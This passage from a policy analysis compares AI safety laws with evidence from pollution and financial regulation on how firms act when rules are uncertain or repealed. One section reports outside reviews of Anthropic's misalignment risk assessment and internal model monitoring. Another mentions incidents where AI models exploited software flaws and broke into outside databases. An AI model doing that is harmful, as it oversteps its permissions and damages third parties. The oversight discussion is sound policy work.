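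Illinois's auditors will check whether each developer follows its own written standards, according to the NYU Stern Center, so a company with modest standards could pass more easily than one with strict ones. Nonetheless, Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the industry's lobbying against the Illinois bill. They may have expected to pass, or preferred a duty that also bound their less prepared rivals.

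Supporters of SB 53's approach don't regard the law as finished. Singer and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, see it mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policies. They say California will have to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents; until it does, the law relies more on trust than on verification.

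### What outside reviewers found behind the documents

Published frameworks reveal little about what happens inside a company. The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic, because it has let METR review parts of its Risk Reports.

The first of these reports, from February 2026, argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. When METR published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along lines the two had discussed. An outside reviewer therefore seems to have changed the report, though this doesn't show whether it changed any decision about a model.

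The August report was more elaborate. Its section on misalignment sets out eight claims, describes how Anthropic monitors its models inside the company, and lists the argument's limitations. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This much analysis suggests that Anthropic wanted to do more than look obedient.

METR was still critical of that section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think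 that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk was low because the models couldn't do much harm, the safety work has not yet faced the conditions it was designed for, and more capable models will test whether the practice lasts. The Illinois approach also has a gap, because an auditor who checks only whether Anthropic produced the report its policy requires could approve a report that METR considers inadequate.

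The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions didn't change during its checks. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that models available in mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Companies that write their own thresholds usually also decide whether they have crossed them, and here a well-informed outsider thought the answer might differ from the company's.

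Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published criticisms are evidence that it can be blunt, but nobody knows what a reviewer with legal powers would have found. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not had a comparable series of reviews, so METR's findings don't show that Anthropic is worse than the others.

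### The federal government changes course

The state laws left decisions about releasing models to the companies. The federal government began to influence those decisions directly in June 2026, when an executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order created the basis for workable oversight but criticises it for being voluntary.

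Companies soon had reason to doubt how voluntary it was. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

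These were changes in product decisions, the kind of evidence that deserves the most weight. In 19 days, one export-control action had a more visible effect on what Anthropic sold than SB 53 had in its first five months. But this doesn't show that the government improved anyone's safety practices. When Conner wrote in October, the administration still hadn't published its framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued to obtain information about the framework. A developer can't build a process to meet criteria it hasn't seen. It can keep good test results ready, which makes a model safer, and stay on friendly terms with officials, which doesn't.

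PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes companies that had relied heavily on President Trump's hands-off approach and were shaken by the change, with some people in the industry wishing for regulation like President Biden's. OpenAI published its own plan the day after the order. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it proposed writing the main state frontier laws into federal law, which would then displace the state versions. Rodrik's account of reform would predict this, since a company that has already paid to meet a rule gains if the rule becomes permanent and its rivals have to meet it too.

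In October the White House and several leading companies agreed on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open. Within five months, federal policy had gone from a voluntary scheme to a forced withdrawal and then to another voluntary document.

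### Competition, incidents or statutes?

There is a fairly strong case that statutes matter little. The leading companies wrote their frameworks without statutes and kept them after the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited competitors when they loosened their commitments, and Anthropic did so while a state law was in force. Incidents may also matter more than statutes. Singer and colleagues note that in the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases, dangers that had been hypothetical. In September 2026, after some of these incidents, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, which no state law required.

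The early frameworks are poor evidence of what companies would do if nobody expected regulation. Google DeepMind published its first one while SB 1047 was before the legislature and days before the Seoul summit. Companies may have hoped that voluntary rules would make binding ones seem unnecessary, or at least shape them. SB 53 later required much the same documents that the companies had designed.

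The argument from competition also supports the view that safety frameworks depend on the law. If Anthropic couldn't keep a promise to pause because its rivals hadn't made one, a rule that bound all of them could have allowed it to keep that promise. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also doubts that the industry can be left to oversee itself. SB 53 couldn't have solved this problem, because it never required anyone to pause.

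On this evidence, the leading developers don't need a law to write a framework or run the tests in it. Their most expensive commitments, such as stopping work on a profitable model, seem much less secure without a law. Anthropic's offer to evaluators falls somewhere in between. It costs little compared with a pause, but Anthropic can withdraw it, and may have reason to if evaluators report something the company would rather keep from competitors and regulators.

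## What do power plants show about investing under a rule that may fall?

Two studies of American coal-fired power plants measured how companies behaved when they doubted that a pollution rule would survive in court. In the first, plants whose owners had more reason for doubt installed less equipment and cut their pollution less. The second found that doubt can also reduce pollution, because it led some owners to close their plants.

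Both studies have a comparison group, which puts them at the top of the earlier ranking of evidence. The researchers also had federal records of each plant's emissions, so they didn't have to rely on managers' accounts. The doubt about regulation came from lawsuits, as it did when xAI's suit led to the pause on Colorado's first AI act.

### A rule that three states might escape

In May 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule. Its main targets were nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, a gas that harms the lungs and causes acid rain. According to *Clean Air After the CAIR Decision* (McCarthy, Parker and Meltz, 2008), the rule covered 28 eastern states and the District of Columbia. Power plants already needed one permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and from 2010 plants in those states would need two. Permits saved from earlier years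 would still cover a full ton each, so owners had a reason to start cutting emissions at once.

An owner could install a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust. Scrubbers are expensive to build but cheap to run, and they take one to two years to install. Low-sulphur coal requires little upfront spending but has higher ongoing costs, and an owner can stop buying it when the contract ends. The owner could also do neither and buy more permits.

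Florida, Minnesota and Texas lie on the edge of the regulated area. They argued in court that the rule shouldn't cover them because their pollution didn't significantly affect the air in other states. North Carolina and several power companies challenged the rule's structure. Owners of every covered plant therefore had some reason to doubt that the rule would survive, and plants in those three edge states had an extra chance of being exempted.

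The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard all the challenges in one case, *State of North Carolina v. EPA* (2008). In July 2008 it found "more than several fatal flaws" in the rule and struck down the whole thing. The EPA asked the court to reconsider, and in December the court let the rule stand while the agency wrote a replacement. Minnesota no longer had to comply, but Texas and Florida did.

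Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, compared 81 coal-burning units in the three border states with 880 in the other covered states, using another 200 units outside the rule as a control group. Among units that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the border states were 12 percentage points less likely than those in other covered states to install one by 2009. Emissions from the border states' units also fell less than those from units in other covered states, and not clearly more than those from units outside the rule. The published article, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), puts the shortfall in pollution cuts at 13% on average.

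Owners in the border states did take some easily reversible measures. They seem to have bought coal with less sulphur while the case was open and gone back to dirtier coal after the ruling, although this result is statistically weak. In 2010, when about enough time had passed since the ruling to build a scrubber, units in Texas and Florida became more likely to get one than units in other covered states. None of the nine Minnesota units without a scrubber got one in 2010 or 2011.

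Units in the border states were younger and already much cleaner in 2004, so the gap could exist because they had less pollution left to cut. When Dorsey matched them with units of similar age and starting emissions elsewhere, the gap shrank only a little. It also persisted among companies that ran plants in both groups of states, so more reluctant managers in the border states are unlikely to explain it. The two groups had behaved alike under an earlier acid rain programme, which none of these states had a special chance of escaping.

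Owners may have held back because the rule was less likely to apply, or because it was worth waiting for the ruling. The comparison can't separate these motives, since either would lead owners to build scrubbers once the court upheld the rule, and the late scrubbers are consistent with both. An open-ended threat such as federal preemption of state AI laws gives companies a reason to hold back mainly because it lowers the chance that the rule will apply.

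Dorsey's estimate of what uncertainty about the rule cost companies fell by about two-thirds between the January 2017 draft and the published version. The January draft put the cost at $386 million, counting extra spending on permits in all three states. The April figure was $252 million, which was $333 million in extra permit costs in Texas and Florida less $81 million that plant owners in Minnesota saved by not building scrubbers they turned out not to need. The published figure is $124 million. These estimates leave out any harm to people's health.

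### Working out what owners believed

The second rule, the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, covered mercury, arsenic and other poisons from coal plants. The EPA completed it in 2012, and widely granted extensions gave most plants until 2016 to comply. Several states sued, and in 2015 the Supreme Court sent the rule back to the EPA for a better justification but left it in force.

Nobody recorded how likely owners thought enforcement was, so Gowrisankaran and colleagues inferred it from what the owners did. They first estimated each generating unit's earnings from hourly records of output, prices and fuel. They then looked at 93 units in states with their own mercury rules, which owners had little reason to doubt because state legislatures had passed them or regulators had negotiated them with the power companies. These units showed how readily an owner installs equipment or closes a unit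 when a rule seems certain. Finally, the researchers calculated what belief about enforcement would best explain the choices at 217 units that faced only the federal rule. If those owners acted more slowly than their profits and costs would predict, the researchers attributed the delay to doubt that the rule would be enforced.

| Year | Units closed | Units that installed equipment | Estimated belief that the rule would be enforced |
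|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 23 | 2 | About 100% |
| 2013 | 18 | 1 | 74% |
| 2014 | 7 | 2 | 43% |
| 2015 | 21 | 9 | About 100% |

Belief that the rule would stand was lowest in the year the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. Owners closed nine units or equipped them to comply that year, and 30 the next.

The 43% is a rough estimate, with a margin of error from about 8% to 78%. A version of the model that assumes the state and federal rules cost the same to meet gives 30%. The fall and recovery appear in both versions, so they are more reliable than the exact low point. The result also depends on whether the model correctly accounts for cheap natural gas, which was making coal plants less profitable in the same years. Gowrisankaran and colleagues advise caution about the figure for 2012.

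### Why early certainty could have meant more pollution

Gowrisankaran and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if owners had learned the rule's fate in 2012 instead of 2016. They kept the odds of enforcement the same, at 79%, the average of the four yearly estimates. Learning early raised the owners' expected profits by $1.39 billion, because fewer of them closed plants or bought equipment unnecessarily. But it left about 3% more units running in 2016 and raised sulphur dioxide pollution by 6.6% over 30 years. The researchers value that harm at $0.652 billion to $1.776 billion.

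An example from the paper shows why. Suppose an owner must decide whether to close a plant before a court rules on a $200 million equipment requirement. The court is equally likely to uphold the rule or strike it down, so the expected cost is $100 million. The owner keeps the plant open if it would otherwise earn $150 million, but closes it if it would earn only $50 million.

When the court rules first, either owner closes if it upholds the rule and stays open if it doesn't. The chance of closure rises from zero to 50% for the more profitable plant and falls from 100% to 50% for the weaker one. When gas was cheap, many coal plants were like the weaker one, so doubt about the rule led some owners to close plants they would have kept running if they had known it would fall.

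The estimated gain in profits falls within the estimated range of pollution damage, so the study doesn't establish whether early certainty would have been better overall. The balance between profits and damage also changed between versions of the study. In a January 2023 draft, Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated the gain in profits at $0.93 billion and the damage at $0.809 billion to $2.206 billion.

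The two studies' results for pollution differ partly because the rules gave owners different choices. Under the first rule, an owner could keep a plant open and buy permits, so doubt about the rule mainly delayed scrubbers. Under the mercury rule, a unit had to meet the standard or close. Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that early certainty would have reduced pollution if closure had been unlikely.

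For AI, the closest equivalent to closing a plant is withdrawing a product. A vendor whose hiring software barely makes money might drop it because a costly law could apply, and any harm from that software would stop. But companies' use of AI is growing quickly, which suggests that few are close to giving it up. Withdrawing a product is also easier to undo than closing a plant. The study estimates that closing a generating unit costs $327 million, while a vendor can put software back on sale when a law falls. The first study is therefore probably the better guide to AI, and it implies that doubt about a law delays safeguards while the products stay in use.

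### How far the comparison with AI holds

Companies have much less to gain by postponing most AI safety work than by postponing pollution controls. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that meeting the mercury rule cost $883 million per unit, about 50 times an average unit's yearly profit. A company's first risk assessment in California should cost several thousand dollars, and much AI safety work is reusable. The same legal uncertainty should therefore have less effect on whether a company invests in an AI inventory or a testing routine than on whether it invests in a scrubber.

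Still, policy uncertainty can reduce spending on people as well as on equipment. Wang, Wurgler and Zhang, in *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment*, found that Chinese firms employed fewer environmental research staff where government subsidies were less predictable. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, found that such uncertainty reduced investment and research spending more at firms with greater exposure to climate change. Neither situation is quite the same as preparing for a legal duty, but both findings weaken the argument that only companies building large equipment delay spending.

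Brooke Wang, however, found that polluting firms adopted more pollution controls, rather than waiting, when American climate policy became less certain. EPA enforcement and penalties also became more likely at those times, which might explain the increase. AI companies have less reason to react this way if, as in New York City, nobody looks for violations.

The switch to low-sulphur coal may have a parallel in AI. A company unsure whether a law will stand could hire contractors to review decisions by hand for a few months and put off building automated monitoring or a permanent testing team. It would have some protection in the meantime, but at a higher running cost.

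Who pays for the equipment also mattered. According to Dorsey, the shortfall in pollution cuts in Texas was more than three times as large at plants that sold power on the open market as at plants whose prices a regulator set. Regulated utilities can often recover the cost of a scrubber from their customers. AI companies have no such guarantee, so in this respect they resemble the plants that sold on the open market.

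The studies can't test for symbolic compliance, where a company adopts a policy without changing what it does. Smokestack monitors measure sulphur directly, so a plant could hardly pretend to have cut its emissions. Symbolic compliance is harder to detect when a recruiter has to review rejected applications, because no instrument measures how careful the review is.

Delay may also do more lasting harm with AI than with power plants. The first rule limited total pollution across the region, so plants that cut late had to make up for some of it afterwards. No similar limit applies to unfair rejections by hiring software, and later testing does not compensate applicants who were unfairly rejected during the delay.

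Power plants and AI companies differ most in how much they can save by stopping protective work after they have started it. A scrubber costs little to run, so its owner has little reason to switch it off if the rule falls. Some owners installed mercury controls under an earlier federal rule and had spent most of the money by the time a court struck it down in 2008. An AI company can still save money after a repeal by reassigning its testers and reviewers. The power plants are therefore better evidence of whether companies begin protective work than of whether they continue it.

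## What did firms keep after financial rules were delayed or struck down?

Financial rules are better evidence than power plants of whether companies continue protective work, because much of the work these rules require is a yearly service that a company can cancel. In the United States, few small companies paid for an outside audit of their financial controls while regulators kept postponing the requirement, and fewer did after Congress removed it. Brokers and insurers seem to have kept many of the changes they made for a rule on retirement advice, even after a court struck it down. The EU has also cut back sustainability reporting, but too recently for a comparable result.

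### Five years of postponement, then an exemption

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 concerns internal controls over financial reporting, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess every year whether these controls work. Section 404(b) adds an attestation, in which an outside auditor tests the controls and gives its own opinion.

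Larger companies had to meet both duties from November 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, gave more time to companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. Their attestation duty was to start in April 2005, but the SEC postponed it several times, finally to 15 June 2010, because of concerns about costs and whether managers and auditors were ready. Five weeks after that date, Congress permanently exempted these companies.

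The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, counted how many of these companies had bought an attestation anyway. The table uses figures from GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013). The last two columns show the share of companies that restated their accounts, meaning they corrected figures they had already published.

| Year | Small companies | With a voluntary attestation | Share | Restated, with attestation | Restated, without |
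|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 6,333 | 80 | 1.3% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| 2006 | 5,858 | 103 | 1.8% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2007 | 5,530 | 160 | 2.9% | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| 2008 | 5,915 | 256 | 4.3% | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| 2009 | 6,285 | 435 | 6.9% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| 2010 | 6,166 | 350 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| 2011 | 5,459 | 299 | 5.5% | 7.7% | 7.6% |

The number of small companies that voluntarily got an attestation rose by 70% in one year to a peak in 2009, and GAO thinks some of them were probably preparing for the requirement to take effect. Even then, 93% of small companies had no attestation, and waiting turned out to be the right choice because they never had to pay for one. By 2011 the number with an attestation had fallen by 31%, although it was still higher than in 2008. The share fell less, from 6.9% to 5.5%, because there were also fewer small companies.

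Some of the 435 may have dropped below the $75 million line and kept an audit they were used to buying, rather than starting a new one. Between 2008 and 2009, the number of larger companies fell by 469 and the number of small ones rose by 370, probably in part because the financial crisis had pushed share prices down. GAO's totals don't track individual companies, so they don't show how many kept an old audit or how many of the 2009 volunteers were still paying for one in 2011.

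The restatement figures are weak evidence that the audits worked. Over the seven years, an average of 7.5% of the volunteers restated their accounts each year, compared with 8.9% of the other small companies. But companies chose whether to buy an attestation, and those with good controls had the least to fear from one. The volunteers were also probably larger, because their total audit fees in 2011 averaged 1.2% of revenue, compared with 3.4% for the rest, even though they were buying more audit work. The yearly rates are unstable too, since no more than 24 volunteers restated in any year, and the gap had disappeared by 2011.

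### What companies saved by skipping the audit

The attestation was expensive, and companies had to pay for it every year. GAO estimated from a survey that companies worth less than $10 billion that obtained one in 2012 paid their auditors an average of about $350,000 for it, or 29% of their total audit fees. Supporters of the requirement had argued that the cost would fall as companies moved from setting up their controls to maintaining them, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site. The average cost did fall, from $821,000 before regulators simplified the process in 2007 to $584,000 afterwards, according to an SEC study that GAO cites.

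GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found the same pattern among companies that outgrew the attestation exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the first year. Fees then generally levelled off, so the increase wasn't just a starting cost. The sample had only 96 companies and doesn't represent all public companies, but it suggests that dropping the attestation would save a company money every year.

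The exemption may not have benefited investors. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They calculated this by comparing fee growth since 2003 at exempt and non-exempt companies, as Free Writings' *Section 404b auditor attestation real costs* (2018) explains. They compared the savings with the cost of weak controls that companies had failed to report. Companies that didn't fix these weaknesses lost $719 million in operating performance. Investors were also slow to learn of the problems, which delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

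The delayed fall in share prices and the poor operating performance shouldn't be added together, because the first mainly moves losses from people who sell early to people who buy too late, while the second is a loss to the company itself. The lost performance alone was still almost twice the savings. The losses arose at the companies that misreported their controls, while every exempt company could save on fees, which helps explain why companies liked the exemption.

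The SEC widened the exemption in 2020 to cover most companies with yearly revenue below $100 million, even if investors held far more than $75 million of their shares. This is a better test of whether companies keep a practice, because the newly exempt companies had been required to have the audit. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019, last revised 2024) found in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement* that they rarely bought it voluntarily.

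The study also found no sign that the companies' controls or accounts got worse relative to those of companies just above the revenue limit. Perhaps the audits had added little. Or perhaps the companies had repaired their controls while auditors were checking and kept the repairs after the yearly audits ended. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also measured control quality by the number of serious weaknesses companies reported, which might miss problems that managers overlook without an auditor. But errors in the accounts didn't increase either, which makes a large hidden decline less likely.

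This result doesn't necessarily contradict Ge and colleagues. Most of the very small companies they studied had never been through the audit, so many of them may never have found and fixed their weaknesses. A company that has been audited for several years is more likely to have done so.

Few companies volunteered, possibly because investors wouldn't recognize them for it. In 2013, companies didn't have to state clearly whether they had an attestation, and GAO recommended that the SEC consider requiring it. The 2020 amendments added a check box for this to the cover of the annual report, according to the Federal Register's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020). The newly exempt companies still rarely bought a voluntary audit, even though they could advertise one by checking the box.

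GAO's survey suggests why. GAO estimated that 80% of companies with an attestation thought it improved their internal controls, but no more than 30% saw wider benefits for themselves, such as easier access to capital. Only a quarter of the companies GAO contacted gave usable answers, but the gap is plausible because an audit can improve a company's controls without bringing in enough money to cover its cost.

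### The self-assessment stayed compulsory

Managers' own assessment of their controls, by contrast, took effect for small companies with financial years ending on or after 15 December 2007, and the exemptions of 2010 and 2020 left it in place. In May 2026 the SEC proposed limiting auditor attestation to its category of largest companies and raising the threshold for that category from $700 million to $2 billion of publicly held shares, according to Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. The self-assessment would remain compulsory for every public company, according to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*.

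The law professor George Georgiev supports simplifying the categories in principle but opposes the proposal in its current form. In a comment letter, he calculated that about 81% of the American companies the SEC analysed would by default need no attestation and could disclose less (Georgiev, 2026). Even a company that has bought the audit since 2004 could therefore no longer be legally required to buy it.

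The law has required the self-assessment throughout, so its survival is not evidence of what companies do voluntarily. It does show that when companies complain about costs, lawmakers tend to remove the outside check and keep the self-assessment, as they did here.

A company's opinion of its own controls is less reliable without an auditor's attestation. A 2009 study by the research firm Audit Analytics, which GAO cites, found that among companies that had declared their controls effective, those without an attestation later restated their accounts at a rate 46% higher than those with one. Part of the difference may reflect size, since smaller companies tend to have fewer accountants, but the result resembles what Ge and colleagues found. AI laws that rely on companies to write their own impact assessments carry a similar risk, because a company can complete the assessment every year and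 still miss, or leave out, a problem that an outsider would have reported.

### A rule that changed what brokers sold

The second case concerns variable annuities, a retirement product that American insurers sell through brokers. The customer's money goes into investment funds, and the insurer later pays it back as income or a lump sum. The insurer pays the broker a commission that averages about 6% of the amount invested and can exceed 10%. Commissions tend to be higher on annuities with higher yearly expenses, so a broker can earn more by recommending a worse product.

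In 2015 President Obama announced a rule requiring brokers who advised on retirement savings to act as fiduciaries, meaning they had to put their clients' interests before their own. The Labor Department issued the rule in April 2016 and gave firms a year to begin complying, but delayed it after President Trump took office. Part of the rule took effect in June 2017, though the department indicated that it would do little to enforce it before July 2019. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in March 2018.

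Egan, Ge and Tang (2020), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied how this affected annuity sales. They combined data on each annuity's quarterly sales, expenses and features with commissions from insurers' mandatory SEC filings. Between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, sales of the most expensive 25% of products fell by 52%, while sales of the cheapest 25% fell by 9%.

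Holding constant the commission, investment options, guarantees and insurer, an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly expenses was associated with an estimated 5.8% lower sales before 2016 and 11.2% lower sales from 2016 on. Sales had therefore become roughly twice as sensitive to expenses. Insurers also introduced cheaper products and closed expensive ones, though more gradually than brokers changed what they sold.

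Companies started preparing before the department issued the final rule. In a March 2016 Deloitte survey cited in an earlier draft by Egan and colleagues, 78% of brokerages and similar firms were already planning or making changes. In a second Deloitte survey, published in August 2017, 48% had cut the number of annuities they offered, and 19% had limited or stopped advice on moving retirement savings between accounts.

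After the court's decision, sales remained as sensitive to expenses in 2019 and the first half of 2020 as they had been since 2016. Egan and colleagues infer that many insurers kept the changes they had made. They quote Todd Giesing, who directed annuity research at an industry institute and had heard from many annuity providers that their changes "remain in place today". Those changes applied to products, business processes and disclosure policies.

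### How much of this was the rule's doing?

People in the industry rejected the study's account. Scott Stolz, who ran the insurance group of the brokerage Raymond James, made the most detailed case in Financial Planning's *Did the DoL fiduciary rule really make variable annuities cheaper?* He pointed out that variable annuity sales had already been falling, from $158 billion in 2011 to $134 billion in 2015, before they dropped to $106 billion in 2016. He wrote that most firms didn't change their practices for the rule until the summer of 2017, after the 2016 drop.

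One of his two other explanations was low interest rates, which led nearly every insurer to cut the income guarantees on its annuities in 2015. Sales of annuities with these guarantees fell by 30% the next year, while sales of those without them didn't change. If the rule had caused the fall, he argued, sales of similarly priced annuities of both kinds should have fallen.

The other was a crackdown by FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, on L shares. These are annuities that customers can leave after about four years instead of seven or more, in return for higher yearly fees. According to Stolz, L shares fell from 22% of sales in early 2013 to 2.4% by the end of 2016. He thought this drop fully explained the collapse in expensive products.

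His objection about timing is the weakest. InvestmentNews' *DOL fiduciary rule hastening death of L-share variable annuities* (2017) reported that insurers had closed L-share products three times as fast in 2016 as before. A senior manager at Wells Fargo blamed both FINRA's audits and the coming rule, calling the combination "the perfect storm". So some firms acted before 2017. Stolz's L-share figures also run from 2013 to 2016, so they don't show how much of the decline came in the single year the study measured.

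The point about guarantees is harder to answer. Egan and colleagues accounted for which guarantees a product offered, but this wouldn't capture an insurer making the same guarantee less generous. Their 52% figure also covers a period that ended just before the department issued the final rule, so if the rule was responsible, brokers must have been reacting to the proposal. That is possible because many firms were already preparing, but it leaves more room for other causes.

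The timing of the change is their best evidence that it wasn't part of a steady decline, which should have made sales gradually more sensitive to expenses from 2013. Sales were about equally sensitive to expenses from 2013 to 2015, and that sensitivity changed sharply in 2016. The annuity industry's trade association suggested other causes, including the pandemic, in InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* (2020), but the pandemic can't explain a fall that happened four years earlier.

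Another of the study's results weakens the claim that the change lasted because of the rule. Average expenses, weighted by sales, were already falling before 2016. Egan and colleagues extended that trend and found that actual expenses dropped well below it in 2016 and 2017 but had met it again by early 2020. The rule may therefore have brought forward a change that would have happened anyway. Stolz reached a similar view from the other side, accepting that the rule had accelerated existing trends.

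The estimated rise in customers' risk-adjusted returns also shrank between versions, from up to 0.92 percentage points a year in the earlier draft to about 0.3 in the 2021 revision.

Legal pressure also continued after the court struck down the rule. The SEC adopted its own standard for brokers, Regulation Best Interest, in 2019 and applied it from June 2020. Several states proposed fiduciary rules, and it was unclear whether the court's decision applied everywhere. In 2018, Massachusetts took action against a firm for allegedly ignoring policies it had adopted to comply with the federal rule. A broker who went back to selling the most expensive products in 2018 might have had to stop again two years later. Egan and colleagues cite the expectation of further regulation as a likely reason that the changes made under the rule did not reverse.

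The annuity case is only partial evidence that such changes last. Companies kept their changes after one rule was struck down, but they expected other rules to follow.

### Sustainability reports in the EU

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to report on matters such as emissions and working conditions. The reports must follow common European standards and be checked by an outside party. The largest listed companies were due to report first, in 2025, on the previous financial year. In April 2025 legislators gave most of the others two more years. In December they agreed to limit the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in yearly turnover, which exempts most of the companies originally covered. The EU's delay to its high-risk AI rules came from the same drive to simplify regulation.

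KPMG, PwC and osapiens have surveyed companies about their plans, but all three gain if companies keep publishing sustainability reports. KPMG and PwC sell advice and assurance on these reports, and osapiens sells reporting software.

Companies' published reports are better evidence. Germany had not written the directive into national law in time for the first round of reports, so its large listed companies only had to follow older, looser rules. Many still used the new European standards, in full or in part, in the reports they published in 2025. They had already done much of the preparation by February of that year, when the European Commission proposed cutting the rules, so it made sense to use it.

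That shows that companies finished work they had nearly completed. It is weaker evidence of whether they will repeat it, and most of these companies are so large that the narrower directive still covers them. A more useful test will be whether medium-sized companies that no longer have to report still publish a second and third report, with the outside check.

### Why the outcomes may have differed

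The American cases suggest three explanations, and the EU may eventually provide a further test.

| | Outside audit of controls | Retirement advice | EU sustainability reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to the duty | Postponed for five years, then lifted for small companies | Delayed, partly applied, then struck down | Delayed, then lifted for most companies |
| Main cost of the practice | A fee every year | Redesigning products and sales, mostly once | Setting up data systems, then a report and outside check every year |
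| Successor rule expected | No, after July 2010 | Yes, from the SEC and states | The narrower directive still applies to the largest companies |
| Demand from outside | Limited | More complaints from customers about conflicts of interest | Varies with lenders and large customers |
| What companies kept | 5.5% had the audit in 2011 | The shift to cheaper products lasted until at least mid-2020 | Not yet clear |

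The first explanation for the difference between the cases is cost. A small company saves the attestation fee every year it goes without the audit. An insurer that has already closed an expensive product and trained brokers to sell a cheaper one saves little by going back, and might have to pay for another redesign. But the annuity changes also have a continuing cost in lost commissions, so the distinction between one-time and recurring costs doesn't fully explain the difference. The companies' behavior fits the pattern that the theory of waiting predicts.

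The second is the expectation of another rule. The attestation figures give some evidence for this that doesn't depend on comparing audits with annuities. The audit remained a yearly expense from 2009 to 2011, but the prospect of a legal duty disappeared in July 2010. The share of small companies with a voluntary audit fell by about a fifth over that period, as we would expect if GAO is right that some volunteers were preparing for the duty. But most of the 2009 share remained, so most of the companies with voluntary audits probably had another reason for them.

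The third explanation, outside demand, could account for some of the rest. GAO found that most studies linked the attestation to greater investor confidence, and a company hoping to grow past the $75 million threshold might have wanted a clean record. In the annuity market, the share of customer complaints alleging a breach of fiduciary duty roughly doubled after the rule was announced, according to the earlier draft by Egan and colleagues. Customers who had learned about brokers' conflicts of interest still knew about them after the court ruled.

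These explanations are hypotheses, and three cases can't establish how much each one matters. The annuity changes cost little to continue, successor rules were likely, and customers were more alert, so any of these might have been enough to keep the changes in place. The cases also measure different things. Most small companies never started the audit, while most brokerages had begun to change before the rule was struck down. The 2020 exemption is the closest American example of companies stopping something they already did, and the yearly audit largely disappeared after it.

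If the hypothesis holds for AI, the yearly outside audit that New York City requires of hiring software would be among the first practices companies dropped after a repeal. The yearly reviews for discrimination that Colorado dropped would also be at risk. A change to the product, such as removing a feature that had disadvantaged older applicants, should last longer because companies pay for it only once. But an annuity can stay on sale for years with the same terms, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. They may have to pay to build and test the same safeguard again for each new model.

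## Which privacy practices survived repeated changes in the law?

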